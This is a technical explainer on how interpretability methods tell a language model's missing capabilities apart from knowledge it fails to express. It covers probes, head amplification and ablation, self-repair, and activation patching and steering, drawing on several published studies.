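2. She runs the model on each question followed by one answer, and saves the activation h at one layer and one token. In a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, h contains roughly 4,000 numbers.
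3. She fits one weight for each of those numbers, plus a constant b, so that 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) comes out close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.
4. She tests the probe on questions it has not seen. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

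This kind of probe only scores answers that someone supplies. If the model outputs "Sydney" and the right answer is still called "readable", that means the probe scores the activation for "Canberra" higher than the one for "Sydney". This tests recognition, much like a multiple-choice question, so partial knowledge can be enough to pass.

A probe's performance depends heavily on which token's activations it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probes worked best at "Hartford", the token that decides whether the response is right. For one Mistral model on trivia questions, the AUC was 0.85 at that token and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

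### Ranking answers from inside and from outside

The most careful attempt to measure unexpressed knowledge is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a scoring method S,

K(q; S) = (number of right–wrong pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) ÷ (number of right–wrong pairs)

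The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save computation. A model knows a fact perfectly under a scoring method S if K = 1, which means that S scores every right answer above every wrong one. Because the definition works with any scoring method, it can be used to compare external methods, which may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, with internal methods, which may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

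Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. These facts are hard to guess, and each question has one clear answer. For each question, they collected each model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, adding the right answer if it was missing. A separate language model labelled the candidates.

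They used three external scores. The first was the probability of the model generating the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of a yes. The internal score came from a linear probe.

The probe gave a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A 40% gap would mean, for example, a K of 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the external score. P(True) was the best external score throughout, and Llama's gap was small because P(True) did well on that model. Asking the models to check an answer therefore recovered some of what they failed to generate.

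One of the paper's examples, a question about which company produces the Volvo B58 bus, shows how the measure works. The model also associates "B58" with a BMW engine. Two candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight. But the probe scored "Volvo" at only 0.080, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065, so it ranked the answers correctly without giving the right ones high scores. A rule that favours answers sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly.

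### Answers the model never gave in 1,000 tries

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. For these questions, Gekhman and colleagues checked how the probe scored the right answer, which they had added by hand. It scored that answer above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

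These cases make failed resampling weaker evidence of a missing capability. An answer with a probability of 0.1% is absent from 1,000 samples 37% of the time. In the invented example from the first section, a sound mechanism that contributes +3 against a rival that contributes −10 would leave the right answer with a probability of about 0.09%, so resampling would rarely find it. But Gekhman and colleagues didn't look for rival mechanisms, so "access failure" is the appropriate label for these errors.

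Luck could produce some of the 9%. Random ranking puts the right answer ahead of n wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1), or about 2% when n is 50. A larger concern is that the added right answer comes from a database, while the wrong candidates are sampled from the model. The probe's training examples had a similar imbalance, because the right ones matched the database's spelling and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes odd answers more common. A good matched control would add a wrong name from the same database, such as somebody else's spouse. If the probe ranked those names first as often as the right answers, it would be responding to how the answer looks.

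Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the models' greedy answers to 23.7%. At least one sample was right on 44.3% of questions, so on about a fifth of questions the model generated a right answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of those right answers were lucky guesses. If the right answer had always been among the samples, the probe would have chosen correctly on 32.0% of questions.

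### Errors whose right answer a probe can pick out

Orgad and colleagues had found signs of the same thing a year earlier. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. These are the main groups of errors:

- In *consistently incorrect* cases, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The right answer appeared at least once in some of these and never in others.
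- In *two competing* cases, a right and a wrong answer each appeared at least five times, at rates that differed by five or less.
- In *many answers* cases, the model gave more than ten different answers.

They then let a probe choose among the 30 answers. When the model was already mostly right, this hardly helped. When it was mostly wrong but occasionally right, split between two answers, or scattered over many, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. (The paper assigns the last of these gains to questions where no sample was right. That must be a slip, since a probe can't choose an answer that isn't there.)

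The "two competing" group is the closest that probes come to showing competing mechanisms. In these cases, the model's output is nearly balanced between two answers, and its activations contain information that favours the right one. Orgad and colleagues speculate that mechanisms favouring likely text override those favouring truth. But two answers can have similar probabilities without two mechanisms, since a single vague association could support both. Finding the mechanisms requires intervening on the model's components.

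### Whether the probe learned the answer itself

A probe with 4,000 weights can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 training examples, including a random one. Good results on the training data are therefore not evidence about the model.

A probe can score well by memorising labels rather than by using information in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task in 2019 to check for this. In a test of whether activations contain a word's part of speech, they gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned the random labels, so any success in predicting them comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. A probe's selectivity is the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task. Probes with an extra layer did almost as well on the random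 labels as on the real ones, while linear probes did much worse on the random labels. A high score from a linear probe is therefore better evidence that the activations contain the part of speech than a high score from a probe with an extra layer.

For factual questions, the equivalent precaution is to test the probe on facts it could not have learned in training. Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also checked that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. The probe therefore couldn't have learned the test marriages from its training data, so that information had to come from the language model. The probe could still have learned general cues, such as tidy spelling, which is why the control with wrong database names matters.

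### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Elazar and colleagues tested for this in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to read a property from the activations, removed the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could read the property. Then they let the model finish its computation and measured how much its word predictions changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In BERT, how easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model's predictions depended on it.

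Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a test that resembles amnesic probing, but after the erasure they scored only the probes, not the models' answers. They trained probes on 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they erased the direction the probes relied on in five of the models, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. This shows that the erasure removed what the probes were reading, but not that the models needed it.

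Adding the probe's direction to the activations of Qwen2 7B while it answered questions lowered its error rate from 56% to 52% at the strongest setting. Random directions changed the error rate by less than a point. So the model uses this direction, but adding it improved accuracy by only about 4 points, even though the probe had an AUC of 0.94.

A probe can find the correct answer in a model's activations even if no mechanism in the model uses that information. Unused information is about as consistent with a missing capability as with an access failure. Finding the answer is therefore strong evidence of competition or access failure only when some restoration also makes the model give that answer.

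### The right answer, a wrong answer or a hard question

A probe that predicts errors might be detecting any of three things, two of which could occur in a model that has never stored the answer.

| What the probe detects | How to test for it | Could a model without the answer produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is right | Rank several answers to the same question | Only by luck or through surface cues |
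| That the model's own answer is wrong | Compare the model's answers across many questions | Yes, if its activations differ when it guesses |
| That the question is hard | Read the activation before any answer exists | Yes, for example if the subject is unfamiliar |

Only a probe's ability to tell which answer to a question is right bears directly on whether the model has the capability. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions correctly and 50 hard ones incorrectly, and a probe detects only question difficulty. Its AUC for separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones is 1. But it gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score, because both answer the same question. Its K is therefore 0, since ties don't count as correct rankings.

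Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that much of what error-detecting probes pick up is question difficulty. For Mistral on trivia questions, a probe on activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, had an AUC of 0.76. A probe on activations from the answer itself reached 0.85. The probes were also much better at recognising questions to which the model would give many different answers (AUC 0.84–0.90) than questions on which it would repeat one wrong answer (0.59–0.67).

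If you label whatever answers a model happens to give, most of the right ones come from questions it knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn to recognise known questions. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. They didn't test whether training on the model's unpaired answers would have worked less well. Their measure, K, also helps avoid the problem because it compares only answers to the same question.

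Confidence is harder to rule out, because a model is usually more confident in answers that are true. Cho and colleagues compared probes with scores based on the model's output, including P(True). On three sets of ordinary questions, P(True) reached an AUC of 0.93–0.95 for Qwen2 7B, and a simple internal classifier reached 0.91–0.97. On such questions, the internal signal may be little more than the confidence already measurable from the output. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, output-based scores reached 0.44–0.64 across four models, while supervised probes reached 0.80–0.94. Confidence can't explain that gap, because the models were confident in the misconceptions.

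Something other than truth might still explain the probes' results on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone gave an AUC of only 0.54, and that a probe reached 0.926 on paraphrases of answers it hadn't seen, which rules out length and exact wording. But true answers in TruthfulQA tend to contradict a popular belief, so a probe could learn to recognise that kind of answer. Consistent with this, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39–0.66 on the three ordinary sets, depending on the model. Orgad and colleagues likewise found across ten datasets that probes rarely transferred better than a score based on logits.

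### Sorting errors by whether resampling reaches the answer

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, sorted wrong answers by whether the model could reach the right one and tested whether a probe could tell the groups apart. They put 4,000 questions about films, books, people and places to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question, and could say "I don't know". The researchers classed a wrong greedy answer as reachable if at least one sample was right. If no sample was right, they classed it as an uncertain error when at most two samples repeated it and a confident error when at least four did.

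| Group | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable errors | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain errors | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident errors | 259 | 83 | 576 |

Sadeghi and Becker trained a probe to separate questions with a right answer among the six from questions without one. It used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Over all questions the AUC was 0.92–0.95 (another analysis in the paper gives 0.88 for Qwen). This overstates the probe's performance, because the models declined to answer most questions, and the probe was mainly separating questions a model would decline from questions it would get right.

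Among wrong answers alone, the probe's AUC for telling reachable errors from the rest fell to 0.61–0.64. It still beat the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen. Entropy was better than the probe at telling uncertain errors from confident ones in all three models, though not significantly so in Qwen. The activations therefore add a little information beyond entropy about which errors are reachable, but none about how confident the model is in the errors that are not.

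The labels limit what even a perfect probe could show here. If the right answer has a 5% chance per try, five samples miss it 77% of the time, and if it has a 15% chance, they miss it 44% of the time. As a result, many errors with a reachable right answer end up in the other groups. Sadeghi and Becker say that their labels describe whether an answer is reachable under their sampling, not whether the model knows the fact. The probe is also applied at a position where the text contains no candidate answer, so it can't rank the right answer above a wrong one. At best it predicts whether the model could find the answer, and that prediction may reflect how familiar the subject is.

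### What a failed probe shows

When a probe finds nothing, the information may be missing, or it may be stored in a form the probe can't read. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so it misses any signal that depends only on how the numbers interact. Suppose one number is +1 if the question is about Australia and −1 if it is about New Zealand, and another number records the candidate city's country in the same way. The candidate fits the question when the product of the two numbers is +1. If the four combinations are equally common, every linear probe for whether the candidate fits has an AUC of exactly 0.5, even though the two numbers together determine the answer and a later layer could easily multiply them.

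A probe with an extra layer could compute the product, but it could also work out whether the two countries match even if the model never compares them. In that case, the probe may have learned the task itself. More flexible probes can therefore detect information that linear probes miss, but their success is weaker evidence of what the model computes.

A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong layer or was trained on the wrong examples. Sadeghi and Becker's probe for unanswerable questions had an AUC of 0.65–0.78 an eighth of the way through the layers, against 0.92–0.95 near the middle. Cho and colleagues tested their TruthfulQA probes on HaluEval, a set of made-up and genuine answers to questions, and got AUCs of 0.18–0.47. Retraining on HaluEval raised the AUC to 0.99, so the activations already contained the information, in a direction almost perpendicular to the one the original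 probe had learned.

A probe's failure is stronger evidence of a missing capability if the same probe succeeds on comparable facts that the model answers correctly. The probe should also fail at every layer and each relevant token after training on questions of the same type, and more training data should not help. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data mattered by halving their training set, which barely changed the probe's performance. Even after all these checks, the result shows only that one family of classifiers can't find the answer. Poor probe performance may also mean little for the model's behaviour. In Gemma 3 12B, Sadeghi and Becker found a direction for truthfulness that barely separated true answers from false ones (AUC 0.60), yet adding it to the activations shifted the model towards true answers.

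## Evidence from amplifying or removing the model's own components

Probes can find information that the model doesn't use. A more direct test is to strengthen or weaken the model's own components and see whether its answer changes. Doubling a head's output gives the model no new fact or rule, so if the answer becomes right, something the model already computed probably supported it. Researchers can also remove the components that push toward the wrong answer and check whether the model then gives the right one. When both interventions work, researchers have identified components on each side of the competition, which rewording and probing can't do. The main risk is that researchers usually use the right answers to decide which components to change, so their choice could itself supply the answer.

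### Counting closing parentheses

Rai and colleagues studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama 7B, and the open model Pythia 6.9B. Each prompt was a comment followed by an unfinished line of code, such as `#print the string 454` and then `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. All seven models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so each model has to pick the right token. The researchers treated each number of parentheses as a separate sub-task, with 350 training, 150 development and 150 test prompts. Within a sub-task, the prompts differ only in the three-digit number.

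Every model got at least 99% of the prompts right when the line needed one or two parentheses. The table shows their accuracy when it needed three or four, and how many of their attention heads passed a test described in the next paragraphs.

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses | Attention heads | Heads passing one sub-task | Heads passing more than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 |
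| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |

Rai and colleagues scored a head on a prompt by calculating the logits it contributes at the last token, and counted it as correct if the right token got the highest logit of the four tokens. They discarded feed-forward neurons whose fixed vector placed none of the four tokens among its 50 highest or 50 lowest, then scored the rest in the same way. A component passed a sub-task if it was correct on at least 70% of the training prompts. They treated it as part of a "sound mechanism" only if it passed more than one sub-task.

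The second condition matters because every prompt in a sub-task has the same right answer. A head that always favours ")))" scores 100% on the three-parenthesis sub-task and 0% on the other three. A head can pass two sub-tasks only if the token it favours changes with the number of open parentheses. Most of the components that passed any sub-task passed only one.

Neurons are more limited because each has a fixed vector. A neuron can favour only the tokens at the top of that vector or, with a negative coefficient, those at the bottom. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama does both, with an average coefficient of −1.04 when the code needs one closing parenthesis and +1.29 when it needs four. But ")))" is also near the top of its vector, so the neuron favours that token along with "))))".

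The best component was a head in layer 30 of CodeLlama, which was correct on nearly all prompts in all four sub-tasks. The whole model averaged 96%, and only 87% on the four-parenthesis sub-task. So the rest of the model sometimes turns the head's correct ranking into a wrong answer. The comparison slightly favors the head, because it only had to rank the right token above three others, while the model had to rank it above its entire vocabulary. The head also depends on earlier layers to compute its input.

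### Amplifying the best heads

Rai and colleagues then ranked the heads, first by how many sub-tasks they passed and then by F1, a score that is high only when recall and precision are both high. A head promotes a token if it gives that token at least half the highest logit it gives any token. Among prompts where a token is correct, recall is the share on which the head promotes it. Precision is the share of the head's promotions that are correct, and no head had high precision.

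The researchers multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, which they chose for each model using the development prompts. They amplified the same heads in all four sub-tasks and at every token. With ten heads amplified, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses, though five heads were enough for three parentheses. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses.

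If a small amplification factor is enough to correct the error, the sound mechanism was already fairly strong. Doubling a head's output adds one more copy of its contribution. If doubling a set of heads turns a wrong answer into a right one, those heads must already have favoured the right token by at least as much as the model as a whole favoured the wrong one. A contribution that had to be multiplied by 25 to correct the same error would be much weaker.

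This reasoning assumes that contributions simply add up, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. A head's own contribution can therefore be larger than its net effect on the output.

### Whether the heads can tell the sub-tasks apart

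Amplifying the same heads in all sub-tasks brought GPT-2 XL to about 100% accuracy on prompts that need three or four closing parentheses, without harming accuracy on those that need one or two. The heads' combined effect must therefore depend on the code. If they always pushed towards "))))", amplifying them would have fixed the four-parenthesis prompts and broken the others.

It may respond to something simpler than parentheses, though. The prompts within a sub-task differ only in a number that doesn't matter, so the experiment contains only four different questions. The number of open parentheses always rises with the length of the prompt, so a mechanism that tracked length would do equally well. A harder test would nest different functions inside one another, or close one parenthesis partway through the line.

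A head could also pass all four sub-tasks by luck. If it had an arbitrary but stable favourite in each one, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing them all, and CodeLlama has 1,024 heads. But if all its heads were like that, about 270 would pass at least two sub-tasks, and Rai and colleagues found only seven that did. The layer-30 head also reads mainly from the first function name whose parenthesis is still open, as a real parenthesis-matching head might.

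Results on ordinary code are mixed. Rai and colleagues amplified 20 heads and ran the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Llama 2 solved nine more problems, Pythia one more and CodeLlama one fewer. These scores show that amplifying the heads did little damage, but they don't show that it fixed parentheses in real programs.

### Whether the labels supplied the answer

Rai and colleagues used the right answers to rank the heads. Choosing ten heads out of 1,200 leaves enough freedom to fit a four-way rule that the model never learned, but they used little of that freedom because they scored each head separately and did not search for combinations that fixed the model's answers.

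Two controls would settle the matter. One is to amplify ten randomly chosen heads by the same factor. The other, borrowed from control tasks in probing, is to rank the heads again with false labels and test whether amplification can make the model follow the false rule. For example, ")))" could be treated as the right answer when the code needs two parentheses. If the model follows the false rule, the procedure can write a rule into the model. Rai and colleagues reported neither control. They compared their ranking with one based on activation patching, which worked about as well in models with over a billion parameters but mostly failed in smaller ones.

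They also didn't identify a competing mechanism. They explain the errors as many "faulty" components outweighing the sound ones, but they amplified the sound ones and removed none of the others. If a model's sound heads favour the right token and its answer is still wrong, its other components must, taken together, favour the wrong one. But that combined effect could come from one mechanism or from hundreds of small, unrelated effects. GPT-2 XL's errors are therefore good evidence of competition, but nobody has located what the sound components are competing with.

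### A recalled fact against a copied one

In an older study, Ortu and colleagues created a conflict and found components on both sides of it. They gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts like the one about Google developing the iPhone, and the model chose the copied answer 96% of the time. Several heads in its later layers raised the score of "Google". Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, supplied about 70% of the head contributions that favoured "Apple".

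Those two heads attend to the word "Google" in the first sentence and lower its logit, which leaves "Apple" ahead if the gap was small enough. They don't recall who makes the iPhone. An attention weight sets how much a head takes from a word, and Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight each head gives to "Google" by five. This changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights but raised factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, changing three weights raised the rate from 30% to 50%. Removing the two GPT-2 heads cut factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

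Lowering the score of "Google" might have led the model to a third answer instead of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues reported that they dealt with this by keeping only prompts whose plain version ("iPhone was developed by") the model completed correctly. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 Small met this condition. The main result held on a properly filtered set, where factual answers rose from 5% to 46%. Copied answers fell by 2,617 and factual answers rose by 2,418, so nearly all the prompts that stopped producing the copied answer produced the factual one instead.

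When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 Small gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time without any change to its heads. That was about as often as it had with amplified heads and the original wording. Much of the copying mechanism's strength had come from repeating the sentence. When the researchers also amplified the two heads, copied answers fell by about 2,000 but factual answers rose by only about 600. On roughly 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, the model gave neither answer. The paper reports 94% factual answers, but that figure leaves out these prompts, and including them lowers it to 64%.

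Two more of their findings limit how far the original result extends. The two heads helped most on cars and computers, where the product's name often includes its maker, as in "Honda Aviator", so the model may have taken some of its "recalled" answers from the prompt. In most other categories the copied answer still won. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found that either disabling the strongest copying head or strengthening the two strongest factual heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The two mechanisms still competed in that model, but the outcome no longer depended on just a few heads.

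### Heads on both sides of an ordinary error

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for competing mechanisms in naturally occurring errors. The tasks require written step-by-step reasoning, such as multiplying long numbers or solving a word puzzle with up to 50 actions. Accuracy drops as the number of steps grows, although each step needs the same skill. A few kinds of mistake account for most of the drop. In the 50-action puzzle, 78.6% of the errors made by Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, came from recalling the wrong name.

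Li and colleagues collected the text just before such a token, both where the model went on to write the right token and where it wrote a wrong one. They then set the output of each of the model's 784 heads to zero, one head at a time, and recorded the change in the probability of the token the model had originally chosen. A few heads were necessary for any sensible answer. Among the rest, the heads that supported right choices hardly overlapped with those that supported wrong ones.

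Removing any one of four heads from the second group raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6 in the error cases. Three further results suggest that this was more than a disturbance that happened to help:

- In a new sample, removing one such head corrected many wrong predictions and largely preserved the right ones.
- Among the 15 heads that mattered most for the repaired answers, 14 also mattered most for answers that had been right from the start. So the model seems to reach the repaired answers by its usual route.
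- Simply blocking the wrong token and sampling another one hardly helped on the word puzzle, and made results worse on multiplication and one of the coding tasks.

The evidence that a correct mechanism exists is stronger than the evidence about what suppresses it. Three of the four heads are in the model's first layer, where a head receives little information beyond the words themselves, so it is unlikely to favour one particular wrong name. Removing such a head may change how the model processes the whole passage, in which case the head contributes to the error without itself pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

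Removing heads during generation repaired only some failures. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose which heads to remove, and used it whenever the main model was uncertain about a token. This raised Qwen2.5's average accuracy over seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%. When they told the system exactly where the errors were, accuracy reached 61.3%, cutting the original error rate by about a third.

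### When amplification changes nothing

GPT-2 Small's failure on the four-parenthesis sub-task looks like a possible case of a missing capability. Rai and colleagues first checked whether the model lacked heads that were accurate on this sub-task. It had one such head, as did GPT-2 Medium, but amplification brought Medium to about 100% accuracy. The two models' heads also had similar F1 scores, and the researchers concluded that some unexplored factor was responsible.

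The single accurate head is weak evidence in both models, because it passed only the four-parenthesis sub-task, and a head that always favours "))))" would pass that too. GPT-2 Medium evidently has several heads that together distinguish four parentheses from three. GPT-2 Small may have no such combination, or may have one that is too weak to determine the output when amplified by a factor of at most 2. Larger factors could help distinguish these possibilities, but they also do more damage. When Rai and colleagues amplified five extra heads in GPT-2 Medium, chosen because they mattered at earlier tokens, the model's accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%. An amplification that fails to correct an error may therefore have strengthened one mechanism while damaging another.

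Arithmetic is a harder test because the answer changes from question to question. Rai and colleagues tested three models on problems with two numbers from 0 to 500 and answers in the same range, and amplified 30 heads.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
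| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

Pythia's 20-point gain on multiplication is less impressive than it looks. Nearly half of the number pairs with a product of 500 or less include a 0 or 1. If the researchers drew evenly from the allowed pairs, a model could answer nearly half the questions by writing 0 or copying the other number. Amplifying heads that copy would then raise the score without making the model better at multiplication. Leaving out these questions would show how much of the gain remains.

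GPT-2 XL's scores of zero on addition and subtraction are the study's best evidence of a missing capability. The same kind of procedure had worked on this model with parentheses, so it can find a suppressed mechanism in GPT-2 XL. But the arithmetic experiment tested only one set of 30 heads, chosen for all four operations together, and did not change any neurons. It also used only one bare question format, so the model may have lacked the capability or failed to access it in that format. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the heads held a strong mechanism for addition that other mechanisms outweighed.

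In a similar case from Li and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 0% on long multiplication both before and after they removed heads at the exact positions of the errors, although the same treatment raised its accuracy on the word puzzle from 70% to 88%. The 0% score doesn't show how often the model gets individual steps right, because a model that gets each of 30 steps right 80% of the time finishes the whole calculation correctly only about once in 800 attempts. To find out whether the model lacks the skill, you'd have to measure how often it gets each kind of step right, before and after the removal.

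### Backups that take over after a removal

Removing components can also mislead researchers, because a model can compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. Because of this compensation, which researchers call self-repair, a component can be important to an answer even if removing it hardly changes that answer.

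Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair, which is how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is removed. They calculated how much the head directly adds to the correct token's logit, then replaced its output with one from unrelated text and recorded how far that logit fell. If nothing compensates, the two numbers match. If the head directly adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text for many later-layer heads across several model families. It was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

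Some of the compensation needs no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final state by a number S that is proportional to the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If the head was in the last layer, with nothing after it to react, the change in the right token's logit is

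Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct contribution)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for around 30% of self-repair. Rescaling can make a head look less important than it is, but it has little effect on which token ranks first, since it multiplies every contribution by the same factor.

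Backup heads, which contribute more when other heads are removed, are a bigger problem for diagnosis. The best-known example is in GPT-2 Small, where three heads called name movers help to write "Mary" after sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss by nearly tripling their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who removed only the name movers could wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

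Gong and colleagues designed a way to find such backups. They remove the main heads first, and then measure how much more important every other head has become:

score of head u = (effect of removing u once the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing u alone)

The effect here is the size of the change in the model's logits, with more weight on the tokens that the intact model considers likely. A head scores 0 if its effect is the same in both conditions, including when it has no effect in either. The comparison is necessary because a completely dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from a useless one in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on each head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing only that head can always tell the two apart. Searching for sound mechanisms by scoring heads one at a time, as Rai and colleagues did, would therefore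 miss a sound head that stays inactive while others do its job.

In GPT-2 Small, the score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, the researchers tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal did damage closest to that of removing the name movers. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the 94% fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. The researchers also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate. The gap between the two names then shrank by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead.

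The method is less proven outside this example. On 12 other test cases in GPT-2 Small, covering several kinds of mechanism, the score agreed with an independent measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to know the main attention heads beforehand, so it can't find a sound mechanism from scratch.

Backup mechanisms can make competition look like a missing capability. If a researcher removes the rival mechanism and the answer stays wrong, the model may have no sound mechanism, or a second rival that had been dormant may have taken over. Gong and colleagues' freezing test could help distinguish these cases. The researcher would remove the rival again while holding the heads that grew in importance at their original outputs. If the answer is now right, the model had a sound mechanism and a backup was hiding it. If the answer is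 still wrong, a missing capability becomes more likely, although an access failure would produce the same result.

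## Evidence from patching and steering activations

Amplifying a head only scales something the model already computes, but patching and steering write new numbers into the model's activations and can therefore add information it never had. If the model then answers correctly, the intervention may have uncovered a capability or supplied the answer.

A patch can easily supply the answer by accident. Suppose the model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", and a researcher copies in an activation from a run on "Canberra is the capital of Australia. The capital of Australia is". If she patches the last token near the final layer, the model will probably answer "Canberra". But by that layer the activation mostly determines the next word, so the same patch would probably also produce "Canberra" after "The capital of France is". The patch would correct the error just as well in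 a model with no stored link between Australia and Canberra.

### How much information an intervention brings in

Interventions differ in how much of the researcher's knowledge of the right answer they can add to the model. The table lists the common ones, from least to most.

| What the researcher writes into the activation | Where outside information enters |
|---|---|
| The model's own activation on the same prompt, moved to another layer | Through the choice of layers |
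| The model's activation on a different prompt | Through whatever the other prompt contains, possibly the answer |
| One vector fitted on other questions | Through the labels of those questions |
| A vector fitted to this question | Through the right answer itself |

Moving the model's own activation between layers adds very little outside information. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 ways to copy an activation from a later layer to an earlier one. A researcher who knows the right answer and picks whichever copy produces it adds at most log₂ 496, or about 9 bits, enough to single out one answer among 496. There is no similarly useful limit on the information added by a vector of 4,096 numbers fitted on thousands of labelled examples.

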